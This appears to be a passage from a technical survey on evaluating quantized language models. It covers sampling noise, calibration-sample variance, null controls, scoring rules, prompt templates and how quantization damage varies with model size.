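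Real benchmarks often look like the last column. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error of a difference due to item noise was typically less than half that due to answer noise. On HumanEval, adding averaging to pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. In the comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

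The proportions of answer noise and item noise depend on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature therefore makes repeated runs agree more closely without making a single run much more informative, which can give a false impression of precision.

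LAMBADA and multiple-choice tests scored by log-probability are the extreme case. They involve no random draw, so each pᵢ is 0 or 1 apart from numerical noise. Averaging five runs of such a test does almost nothing to reduce the standard error, so reducing it requires more items.

Even a little sampling randomness flips many written answers. Kübler and colleagues ran the unquantized 8B model on MMLU-Pro ten times at a temperature of 0.3, and about 20% of items flipped each time, roughly as many as with 4-bit quantization.

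One run of each model is enough for a valid McNemar's test if the random draws for different items are independent. A flip counts the same whether it comes from quantization, a random word choice or the order of addition, so the standard error √(flip rate/N) already includes answer noise. Having each model answer every item several times makes the comparison more sensitive, but it also turns the scores into fractions such as 3/5, so the evaluator has to replace McNemar's test with a test based on the standard error of the average difference per item.

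### Why a few repeated runs give poor error bars

Some papers run a benchmark three or five times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This leaves out item noise, since every run uses the same items, and it measures answer noise inaccurately. Wang gives the example of five runs on 100 items, each with a 50% chance of a right answer. The variance calculated from the five total scores is typically wrong by about 70%. The same data give an estimate that is typically wrong by only about 3% if one calculates the variance of the five answers to each item, averages over the items and divides by 100.

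Averaging over many answers can also make a difference statistically significant when it is too small to matter. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point difference. With enough answers per question, the difference becomes statistically significant. But if both models submit the majority of many answers to each question, both approach 100% and the difference disappears. An evaluator who averages over many answers therefore still needs an equivalence margin, and should test the model in the way people will use it.

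The more accurate estimate from individual items requires the randomness to affect each item separately. New random draws for each answer meet this condition, but Wang points out that a new training run does not, because it changes the model that answers all the items. A new calibration sample also changes the model, since it produces a new set of weights that may be slightly better or worse on the whole benchmark. This variation can be measured only by quantizing the model again with another calibration sample.

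### The same method with a different calibration sample

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh asked whether the choice of calibration sample can change whether GPTQ or AWQ performs better. For each of four models, Singh drew five calibration samples of 128 segments from the same web corpus and quantized the model to 4 bits with both methods on each sample. Both methods received the same text in the same order, so a difference between them can't come from different data. Singh then evaluated each quantized model on MMLU and GSM8K, which gave eight combinations of model and benchmark.

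In the table, the gap is the difference between the two methods' average scores, and the range is the difference between the best and worst scores among a method's five copies. The last column shows whether GPTQ scored higher with at least one sample and AWQ with at least one other.

| Model and benchmark | Gap (points) | GPTQ range (points) | AWQ range (points) | Order reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
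| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.84 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.68 | 1.40 | 3.30 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 3.09 | 6.38 | 2.93 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 1.78 | 1.10 | 3.40 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.63 | 1.57 | 1.24 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 4.80 | 3.50 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1.72 | 4.00 | 2.55 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.32 | 3.30 | 2.60 | yes |

The order of the two methods reversed in five of the eight cases. In seven, at least one method's range was as large as the gap between the methods. A single comparison would mislead less often than five times in eight, because a case counts as a reversal even if only one of its five samples gives a different order. Still, a researcher who quantized Llama-3.1-8B once with each method could have reported either one as better.

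The evidence is stronger on MMLU than on GSM8K. On MMLU, the ranges were between 5.5 and 17.5 times the standard error of a paired comparison. Random changes in a few close calls can't produce ranges that large, so some calibration samples gave better models than others. On the 1,000 GSM8K items that Singh used, the ranges were only about 2 to 3.5 standard errors. A range of about 2 is expected if changing the sample only changes the close calls at random, assuming that two copies made with the same method disagree as often as GPTQ and AWQ do. The reversals on GSM8K show that the ranking is unstable, but not that any sample was better than another.

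Adding test items would not remove the instability on MMLU. The five copies span 4.0 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so a single GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B may well score two points above or below the method's average. The average of five copies has a standard error of about 0.8 points. In three of the five cases with a reversal, the average over all five samples gave the same winner in more than 95% of bootstrap resamples. In the other two, both on GSM8K, even the average was unstable. Singh does not claim that five samples are generally enough.

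Variation from the choice of calibration text matters when a paper uses one quantized copy of a model as evidence about a quantization method. Somebody who has downloaded a particular copy and wants to know whether it is as good as the original can ignore this variation, because the paired test answers that question. Plain rounding, NF4 and LLM.int8() aren't affected, since they need no calibration text.

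### Conflicting findings on calibration data

According to Singh, earlier studies disagree about how much calibration data matters. Williams and Aletras (2024) found that benchmark results varied substantially between calibration sets. Paglieri et al. (2024) found that the older OPT models were sensitive to the calibration set but that newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, were robust. They tested sets in several languages and one made of random punctuation and spaces. A modern model that tolerates random punctuation would probably also tolerate another random draw from the same corpus.

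Singh argues that both findings can be true, because neither study measured the gap between two methods. When two methods are less than two points apart, a variation that looks small next to the baseline's score is enough to reverse their order. That explains the reversals but does not fully resolve the conflict. A range of 4.0 points on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B is large, and it came from a milder change than those Paglieri et al. tried on the closely related Llama-3-8B. Differences in the software, the exact models or the benchmarks may be responsible. Until somebody runs both experiments with the same setup, it seems safer to assume that the calibration sample matters for a given model and method unless a repetition shows otherwise.

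Numerical noise can also affect the quantization itself. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, quantized Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ several times, using the same calibration text. On the same type of GPU, repeating the run a week later reproduced every weight exactly. On another type of GPU, or with a setting that only changes the order of addition, 41% to 42% of the weights differed. GPTQ passes each column's rounding error on to later columns, so a tiny early discrepancy can change the quantization level of many later weights.

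The resulting models were still about equally good. Their divergences from the original model's token probabilities mostly differed by less than 2%. The one larger difference, about 5%, was due to a single stretch of text. Helcig and colleagues therefore do not interpret differences below about 3% in this measure.

### Running the baseline twice

A null control is a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. The simplest one for a quantized model is to test the baseline twice and treat the second run as the quantized version, so any difference between the two runs is noise.

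When Kübler and colleagues reran the same command, the two scores differed by 0.02 points. That is only one random draw, so a larger difference is not necessarily real. The flip rate between the two runs, 1.31%, is more useful because it gives the typical size of such differences, a standard error of 0.07 points.

The second run should also vary things that ought not to matter, such as the order of the items. Abbas and colleagues found a noise floor of exactly zero when they repeated an LLM.int8() test with identical batches, but shuffling the items changed up to 6.4% of the answers.

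Kaplan (2026) designed the experiment in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* around null controls. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each responded to 220 prompts at a temperature of 0.7, and another language model rated every response from 1 to 7. The unmodified version of each model responded to each prompt twice, and each altered version responded once. An altered version's score on a prompt is its rating minus the average of the unmodified version's two ratings.

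The two baseline responses provide the first null control. Both are random draws from the same model, so the expected difference between their ratings is zero even if the judge is biased. Using two also makes the baseline less noisy. In a pilot with one baseline response per prompt, a poor one made all the altered versions look good at once, and their scores on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.49. With two responses, the correlation fell to 0.12.

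The second null control checks the software. It uses speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster draft model propose tokens that the full model accepts or rejects. Suppose the full model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The strict rule accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, full/draft), which is 0.75 for "tea" and 1 for "coffee". "Tea" is therefore the output 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. After a rejection, the rule draws from the tokens to which the draft model gave too little probability, here only "coffee", which brings its share to 40%. The output probabilities match the full model's, apart from tiny numerical discrepancies. Kaplan used the 4-bit model as the draft model, so any real difference in ratings would indicate a bug in the code. During development, this control exposed two such bugs,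 which would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Second baseline response minus the first | −0.05 (−0.18 to +0.08) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.25) |
| Lossless speculative decoding | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| 4 bits (NF4) | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to +0.04) |
| 3 bits (HQQ, which needs no calibration data) | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

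The numbers are average differences on the seven-point scale, with 95% intervals. The 3-bit losses are far outside the range the null controls produced, but the 4-bit results are not. For Llama, the 4-bit model's apparent loss of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.14 measured for a technique that cannot cause a real loss.

That reading of −0.14 is significant on its own, and Kaplan couldn't explain it. It may be chance, since with four null comparisons the probability that at least one falls outside its 95% interval is nearly one in five. But the deficit was concentrated in the hardest problems, where responses also averaged 1,185 tokens against the baseline's 874, and that looks more like a remaining fault. A further control, in which the full model served as its own draft model, was too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

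Most of the noise came from the model, not the judge. When the judge rated the same Qwen response twice, the standard deviation per rating was 0.26 points. The difference between the ratings of two baseline responses to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.94 points. A better judge would therefore narrow the intervals very little, but more prompts would help.

The 40 hardest prompts, 27 mathematics problems and 13 programming tasks, have answers that a program can check. The counts for Qwen show how misleading a single small run can be:

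| Run | Solved, out of 40 | Same outcome as the first baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, first run | 27 | – |
| Baseline, second run | 22 | 31 |
| 4 bits | 24 | 35 |
| 3 bits | 14 | 27 |

The second baseline run scored 12.5 points below the first, a drop that many readers would have attributed to quantization if its row had been labeled "4-bit". The two runs differed on nine prompts, with seven losses and two gains, which gives p = 0.18 in McNemar's test. The 4-bit model differed from the first baseline run on fewer prompts than the second baseline run did. By contrast, all 13 of the 3-bit model's flips were losses, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

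Measuring how much the choice of calibration data affects a GPTQ or AWQ result requires a second quantized copy made from a different calibration sample. Rerunning the baseline doesn't measure this, because the baseline uses no calibration data. If the two copies' scores differ from each other as much as either differs from a competing method's score, one copy per method isn't enough to tell which method is better.

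## Prompt format and scoring rules

Running the baseline twice reveals random variation, but not an error that recurs in every run. Such an error can come from the evaluation software, which turns each item into a prompt and applies a rule to decide whether the answer is right. If the prompt or rule suits the baseline better than the quantized model, adding more items and runs makes a false difference look more certain.

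### LAMBADA scores that cannot be compared

Under the usual LAMBADA rule, the model must predict every token of the missing word correctly. A shortcut is to check only the last token. If a tokenizer splits "Flannery" into "Fl", "ann" and "ery", the model then sees the passage plus "Flann" and only has to predict "ery", which it could do without having read the passage.

*SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) scored two models of about 200 million parameters this way, and they got 80.2% and 80.6%. Under the whole-word rule, *Pythia* (2023) reports 32.8% for a model with 160 million parameters and 70.5% for one with 12 billion. Liu explains the shortcut and warns against comparing the scores with published ones. The shortcut may not account for the whole gap. If such a small model got all of the split words right and a third of the unsplit ones, about 70% of the words would have to be split for it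 to score 80%.

The shortcut's benefit also depends on the tokenizer, because a tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces leaves less to predict. *LAMB* (2026), which introduces a language model for Latin, scores whole words for this reason.

Whole-word scoring has two versions. The LM Evaluation Harness checks that each token of the target word is the model's most likely next token. The method in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020) lets the model generate tokens until it reaches the end of a word, then compares that word with the target. If the target is "camera" and the model would write "cameraman" as "camera" and "man", it passes the first check but fails the second.

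Spaces matter too, because most tokenizers treat a space as part of the word that follows it. A stray space at the end of a prompt makes the model start the next word with a less usual token. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automatic grading, obtained very different documents from prompts that differed only by up to two spaces at the start or end.

The passages also come in two versions. The original test set is in lower case, with punctuation separated from the words, while OpenAI prepared a version with ordinary formatting. EleutherAI, which develops the harness, warns in a comment in the program file *tasks.py* against comparing accuracies across the two.

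Some published scores also include a filter. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model scored 52.66% in 2019, and most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The same model scored 63.24% with a filter that ruled out stop words (very common words such as "the"). In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a thread on Hugging Face, the user david5819 reported 32.56% for the smallest GPT-2 model, compared with 45.99% in its official description. Two versions of the harness produced exactly the same 32.56%, which is close to the *Pythia* score for a model of similar size. Nobody in the thread found the cause of the discrepancy, but the official figure probably includes the filter.

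All of these gaps are at least ten times the one-point differences that people attribute to quantization. Two LAMBADA scores are comparable only if they use the same text, word rule, filter and prompt. Comparing a quantized model with its baseline can still be valid under an unusual procedure, as long as both were tested the same way.

### One model, two HellaSwag scores

Multiple-choice benchmarks have a similar problem. The table shows published scores for the same 16-bit model, LLaMA-2-7B, from Huang and colleagues, *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* and *EfficientQAT* (2024), which introduces another quantization method.

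| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues | *Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* | *EfficientQAT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 73.92 | 73.92 | – |
| Winogrande | 69.06 | 69.22 | 69.22 |
| HellaSwag | 75.98 | 57.13 | 57.16 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.16 | 43.52 | 43.52 |
| ARC-Easy | 74.54 | 76.26 | 76.26 |
| PIQA | 79.05 | 78.07 | 78.07 |

The last two columns agree almost perfectly, and *EfficientQAT* states that its scores are "acc" and not "acc_norm". These are the harness's names for two ways of ranking the options. The first adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, and the second divides that sum by the option's length. Suppose one option has two tokens and a total of −1.7, and another has four tokens and a total of −2.0. The first option wins on the total. Per token, the second wins, with −0.50 against −0.85. (The harness measures length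 in bytes, but the effect is the same.)

Huang and colleagues probably used the normalized version, which raises the HellaSwag score by 19 points and lowers the ARC-Easy score by almost 2. Their 4-bit model scores 73.36 on HellaSwag, 2.6 points below their own baseline. It would appear to have gained 16 points if it were compared with the baseline in either of the other two papers.

### Why an error shared by both models does less harm

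It might seem enough to use the same rule for both models. Abbas and colleagues show when it is and when it isn't. They write the measured change in a score as

measured change = true change + change in the instrument's error

where the instrument is whatever turns the model's output into a score. For a yes-or-no outcome, let π be the true rate, s the share of true cases that the instrument detects, and c the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. The measured rate is

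m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

With f for the 16-bit model and q for the quantized one, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

If the instrument works equally well on both models, the last two terms are zero. The first term is the true change times a factor that is between 0 and 1 for any instrument better than guessing. In that case, the measured change can be too small, but it can't have the wrong sign or appear where there is no true change.

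Take a detector that recognizes 80% of a model's refusals and wrongly flags 10% of its other responses:

| Case | True refusal rate | Refusals detected | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 60% | 80% | 52% |
| Quantized, same detector error | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Quantized, new wording | 60% | 70% | 46% |
| Quantized, new wording | 65% | 70% | 49% |

In the second row, the true rate falls by 10 points but the measured rate falls by only 7. In the last two rows, the quantized model words its refusals differently and the detector misses more of them. The measured rate falls by 6 points in one case although the true rate is unchanged, and by 3 points in the other although the true rate has risen by 5.

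Abbas and colleagues found a mild form of this in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their first keyword detector missed refusals that one model family wrote with a curly apostrophe. The corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals after 4-bit quantization, while an estimate calibrated on responses labeled by two people puts the fall at 3.6 points. By that estimate, the other 1.1 points were responses that people would still have called refusals. The calibrated figure is also uncertain because it assumes that, among responses the automatic instruments classify the same way, the share of true refusals is the same at every precision. With only 100 labeled responses, they couldn't test this properly.

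### Four scoring rules for the same effect

Nobody has labeled the measurement errors on multiple-choice items, so Abbas and colleagues compared scoring rules with each other. They tested the same eight models under two protocols at three precisions: 16-bit, LLM.int8() and NF4.

In cloze scoring, the usual log-likelihood method, the model processes only one option at a time. They ranked the options in three ways: by the sum of the token log-probabilities, by the average per token, and by the sum minus the option's log-probability after the word "Answer:" alone. The third corrects for options that are likely whatever the question. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the most probable letter counts as the model's answer. They ran lettered scoring with the options in their published order and in reverse.

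The 4-bit version of SmolLM2-1.7B gave these results on 2,000 two-option items from HaluEval:

| Scoring rule | Change from 16 bits (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze, average per token | +9.8 | yes |
| Cloze, sum | +0.8 | no |
| Lettered, published order | −13.6 | yes |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 | yes |

The gain in the first row is too large to be sampling noise. An earlier run with the same rule gave a gain of 9.7 points with a flip rate of 14%, which puts it more than 11 standard errors above zero. A paper that used only this rule would have reported strong evidence that 4-bit rounding improves the model, whereas one that used letters would have reported strong evidence of damage.

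Part of the accuracy loss in the lettered format comes from position preference. HaluEval's published order always puts the correct answer first, so a model that begins to favor the second option loses accuracy even if it can still tell correct answers from made-up ones. The two lettered figures imply a change of about −1.0 points in the reversed order. Position preference therefore accounts for about 6.3 of the 13.6 points lost, and the remaining 7.3 don't depend on the order. The gap between the two cloze results may come from answer length, because HaluEval's correct answers are often a few words long and its made-up answers are often full sentences.

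Some of the models hardly used the content of the options. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Quantization to NF4 significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three.

### Disagreement beyond noise

One case could be an exception, so Abbas and colleagues compared cloze and lettered scoring over 64 changes due to quantization, from eight models, two quantized precisions and four sets of items. The changes measured by the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

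Noise alone would keep this correlation below 1, even if both protocols measured the same thing. To find out how far below, they split each set of items at random into halves, 1,000 times, and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. The correlation was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. Two equally noisy measurements of the same underlying change could reach a correlation of about

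√(0.70 × 0.84) = 0.77

with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.83. The observed 0.10 is far below that. By contrast, the sum and average versions of cloze scoring had a correlation of 0.60, close to their own ceiling of 0.62.

Position preference doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Averaging the lettered scores over every rotation of the options, so that each option appeared once in each position, still gave a correlation of only 0.13 with cloze scoring.

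Ten changes were significant under cloze scoring with the per-token average. Only one of them, a loss of 3.9 points by Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy, was also significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules. None of the six significant 4-bit effects on HaluEval passed that check. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, none of the 48 tests under cloze scoring showed a significant change, compared with 10 of 32 under lettered scoring. The correct answer also comes first in TruthfulQA, so these changes may largely reflect answer position.

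Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, and suggest treating an effect as established when it has the same sign and is significant under every normalization. This guards well against effects that depend on one rule, but it doesn't prove that an effect is real, because all the cloze rules start from the same token probabilities and could share an error. It can also exclude a real but small effect, which can easily miss significance under one of the three rules. Lettered scoring isn't always worse, since four of the eight models scored higher with it on ARC-Easy.

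The experiment included no model above 1.7 billion parameters and only one lettered template. Larger models may depend less on the scoring rule, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

### Prompt templates

A template is the fixed wording around each item. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, shows that the same template can help one model and hurt another. A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word is missing, so the researchers added solved fill-in-the-blank examples. Compared with the zero-shot format, this raised the largest model's accuracy by 10% and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%.

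To compare the effects of templates and quantization, Zhuang and colleagues tested four models on 50 MMLU questions with three templates. The first used "Question:" and "Answer:", the second used the shorter "Q:" and "Options:", and the third put the options in the running text before "The answer is". The range in the table is the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst templates, and the last three columns show the 4-bit score minus the 16-bit score.

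| Model | Range, 16 bits | Range, 4 bits | Change, template 1 | Change, template 2 | Change, template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 10 | 8 | 0 | +6 | +4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6 | 8 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 4 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

All figures are in points. The ranges run from 2 to 10, while the largest effect of quantization in the main experiment was 3.2. In three of the four models, quantization appears to help with some templates and hurt with others.

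This is weak evidence, however, because each of the 50 questions is worth 2 points. If two templates gave different outcomes on 20% of the questions, chance alone would produce an average range of about 7.6 points. The average range here is 6.5, so the results are compatible with the three templates being equally good on average. Zhuang and colleagues call their findings about the ranking of templates exploratory.

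They also conclude that testing with a single template adds the variation between templates to the noise of a quantization comparison, but this overstates the problem if both models use the same template. If a template makes the test equally harder for both models, that effect mostly cancels in a paired comparison. Only the part of a template's effect that differs between the two models can create a false quantization effect, and measuring that part takes far more than 50 questions.

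### Reading the answer out of the text

When a model writes out its solution, the scoring software has to find the final answer in the text. One kind of filter accepts only a number that follows a fixed marker, and another takes the last number in the response. A correct solution that ends "so she has 18 eggs left" fails the first and passes the second.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh changed only this filter, and an unquantized model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical responses. This is one model on one benchmark, but the 33-point gap is larger than any compression effect in that paper.

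If the higher figure is right, the first filter accepted only 41% of the correct solutions. Suppose quantization leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged but makes it follow the expected format slightly more often, so that the filter accepts 46% of them. The score would then rise from 23.2% to 26.0%, an apparent gain of 2.8 points.

Singh also measured how many items flip when only the evaluation settings change, using unquantized Qwen2.5-1.5B on 400 MMLU questions and 200 GSM8K problems. On the same items, ten quantized versions of the model had average flip rates of 19.9% on MMLU and 28.7% on GSM8K. Five changes of settings caused between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many flips as quantization did, and changing the answer filter caused the most. A comparison between a new quantized result and an old baseline score could therefore mostly reflect a change of settings.

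### What to hold fixed, what to vary and what to report

Both models need the same items, prompt text, solved examples, scoring rule, answer filter and software version, and the same batches where batching affects the result. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the harness's change log, describes a bug in version 0.4.0 that sometimes cut off generated answers too early. A bug like this does more harm to the model that writes longer answers.

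A full description of the procedure takes only a few lines. *Voltic* (2026), for example, states that it used the harness's task definitions and OpenAI's version of LAMBADA, with batches of 64, no special token at the start and a limit of 2,048 input tokens. It also states that an answer counted as correct only if every token of the final word was right.

Holding the procedure fixed removes accidental differences between the two tests, but an evaluator must run both models under several procedures to find out whether the result depends on the procedure. Zhuang and colleagues recommend at least three templates, chosen in advance and applied to the same items at both precisions. For multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can also vary the normalization and, with lettered options, their order. Much of this requires no extra computing if the evaluator keeps the raw data. Abbas and colleagues advise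 saving every option's score, since a test can't be rescored from the chosen options alone. Saving the responses likewise lets the evaluator try different answer filters later.

An effect can be significant under one scoring rule and not under another even when the two estimates are close together, so a difference in significance doesn't prove that the rules disagree. A direct test scores each item under each rule as +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no flip, then subtracts the second rule's score from the first's. The mean difference shows how much the measured effect depends on the rule, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N. Abbas and colleagues used a sign test on the same item-by-item comparison and found significant disagreement between cloze and lettered scoring in 13 of 64 cases.

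If the results agree across scoring rules, the evaluator can report the one from the rule chosen in advance and mention the others. If they disagree, the report should give each result with its interval and name the rule. For example, 4-bit quantization of SmolLM2-1.7B raised HaluEval accuracy by 9.8 points under one cloze rule, had no clear effect under another, and lowered it by 7.3 points with lettered options in balanced order. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the rules measure different things. Someone who plans to use the model in one way, such as having it choose from a lettered list, can give most weight to the rule that matches that use.

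## What small models can and cannot show

The models whose results depended heavily on the scoring rule all had fewer than two billion parameters. Researchers with a single graphics card often test quantization on models of about this size, because the 16-bit baseline also has to fit in memory. This causes three problems. A small model's accuracy may already be so close to chance that quantization can hardly lower it. Rounding may affect small models differently from large ones. A result from one or two models may not hold for others.

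### Scores close to chance

Zhuang and colleagues tested four models on 500 questions from ARC-Easy, where guessing among four options scores about 25%:

| Model | 16 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The standard error of a 25% score on 500 questions is 1.9 points, so the two smaller models' scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The small changes in their scores after 4-bit rounding are therefore not evidence that they tolerate it.

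A simple model shows how guessing dilutes a loss. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m

and a loss of knowledge lowers the score by only 1 − 1/m times as much, or three quarters with four options and half with two. At the same flip rate, detecting a given loss of knowledge therefore takes 1.8 times as many items on a four-option test as on a test without guessing, and four times as many on a two-option test.

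On four-choice questions, a model that can answer 60% of the items and guesses on the rest scores 70%. If rounding makes it lose a tenth of those answers, its score falls to 65.5%, a drop that a 500-item test will usually detect at a flip rate of 10%. Pythia-2.8B's score of 27.4% corresponds to answering only 3.2% of the items without guessing. Losing a tenth of those answers would lower its score by 0.24 points, and losing all of them would lower it by 2.4. For OPT-2.7B, losing all of them would lower the score by 0.8 points. The minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points, so the test would probably have missed even a total loss in either model.

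Guessing also adds noise. If rounding replaced every guess with a new random one, 37.5% of the guessed items would flip, and at that flip rate the minimum detectable difference on 500 items is 7.7 points. Using more items doesn't make the comparison informative, because two models that are both guessing have the same true accuracy. With enough items they will pass an equivalence test, however badly rounding has damaged one of them.

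A low score can come from the test format as well as from the model. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, fell to chance on ARC-Easy when it had to choose a letter. In that format, 4-bit rounding had no significant effect. When they instead ranked the options by average log-probability per token, the same rounding cost the model 4.0 points, a significant loss. (The other two log-probability rules found no significant loss, so the evidence for real damage is only moderate.)

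Lee and colleagues report a clearer case, in which 4-bit rounding with AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K, where the model writes out its answers, from 33.4 to 18.0. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the score rose from 1.3 to 4.3 on a scale where guessing earns about zero. Someone who had run only GPQA would have reported an improvement, even though the model was badly damaged.

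### Why LAMBADA still works for small models

A model that guesses at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens almost never gets a LAMBADA passage right. Picking a name from the passage works more often, but a LAMBADA score of 25% still reflects real ability, whereas random guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Easy.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared two designs of a 125-million-parameter model at full precision. Both were at or near chance on HellaSwag and Winogrande, so Oskin relied on LAMBADA and on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The new design led on LAMBADA by 0.9 points after one pass through the training text and trailed slightly after a second (27.3% against 27.5%). The 0.9-point lead was about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. Small models score high enough on LAMBADA for a drop to show, but small differences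 can still be sampling error.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity on LAMBADA instead of right-or-wrong accuracy. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the correct word, and lower is better. For models with 160 million parameters, the paper's new training method lowered average perplexity from 405 to 338, while accuracy on the two-option test PIQA rose only from 60.5% to 60.8%. However, perplexity varied by about 40 between training runs, so with three runs per method even the large drop is uncertain.

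### How the damage changes with size

The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from comparing models in one family. The table gives Lee and colleagues' average score changes after rounding the weights to 4 bits with AWQ. The first set of six benchmarks includes MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The second set is harder and includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval.

| Llama model | Baseline, first set | Change (points) | Baseline, second set | Change (points) |
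|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 47.8 | −5.72 | 11.6 | −2.85 |
| 3.2, 3B | 61.5 | −1.69 | 20.4 | −1.17 |
| 3.1, 8B | 69.2 | −1.81 | 23.0 | −2.06 |
| 3.1, 70B | 78.8 | −0.06 | 40.6 | −0.25 |
| 3.1, 405B | 81.9 | +0.31 | 47.7 | −5.04 |

On the first set, the 1B model lost by far the most and the two largest models lost almost nothing. On the second set, the 1B model lost 2.85 points, not much more than the 8B model, but that was a quarter of its score, so a loss in points can mislead. The 405B model's loss comes almost entirely from IFEval, where its score dropped from 76.2 to 47.5. The two smallest models also belong to a later release, so size is not the only difference between these models.

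The pattern disappears at 8 bits. With FP8, the average change on the first set was between −0.35 and +0.30 points at every size. A small model is therefore a more reasonable stand-in for a large one when testing FP8 than when testing 4-bit weights.

Flip rates also tend to fall with size among larger models. In the LAMBADA results of Dutta and colleagues, 4-bit GPTQ flipped about half as many items in the 70B Llama-2 chat model as in the 7B one. Below two billion parameters there is no such regularity. These are Abbas and colleagues' results for two families after 4-bit rounding with NF4:

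| Model | HaluEval change (points) | HaluEval flips (%) | TruthfulQA flips (%) | Refusal flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.3 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | +6.1 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +9.7 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −8.8 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.4 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Flips on TruthfulQA became slightly rarer with size in both families, but refusals of harmful requests became much less stable with size in SmolLM2 and more stable in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B already refused 99.8% of the requests at 16 bits, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise.

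*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) covers more families at lower precision. The study asked 27 quantized models from 13 families, of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to define 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, larger models kept more of their definitions, and the rank correlation between size and robustness was 0.72. That figure excludes three models of 3.1 to 3.8 billion parameters whose quantized versions produced almost nothing usable. Including them lowers the correlation to about 0.62, as calculated from the published table. In five of six families, the larger model lost less.

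Testing only part of a range of model sizes can be misleading. Qwen2.5 models lost 20% of their correct definitions at 0.5B, 67% at 1.5B, 100% at 3B and 4% at 7B. A researcher who could only run models up to 3B would have concluded that larger models lose more. At 4 bits, the most common format did no significant harm to any model of 1B or more, while the two smallest models lost 12.5% and 7.6% of their correct definitions.

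### Outlier features and the 6.7-billion threshold

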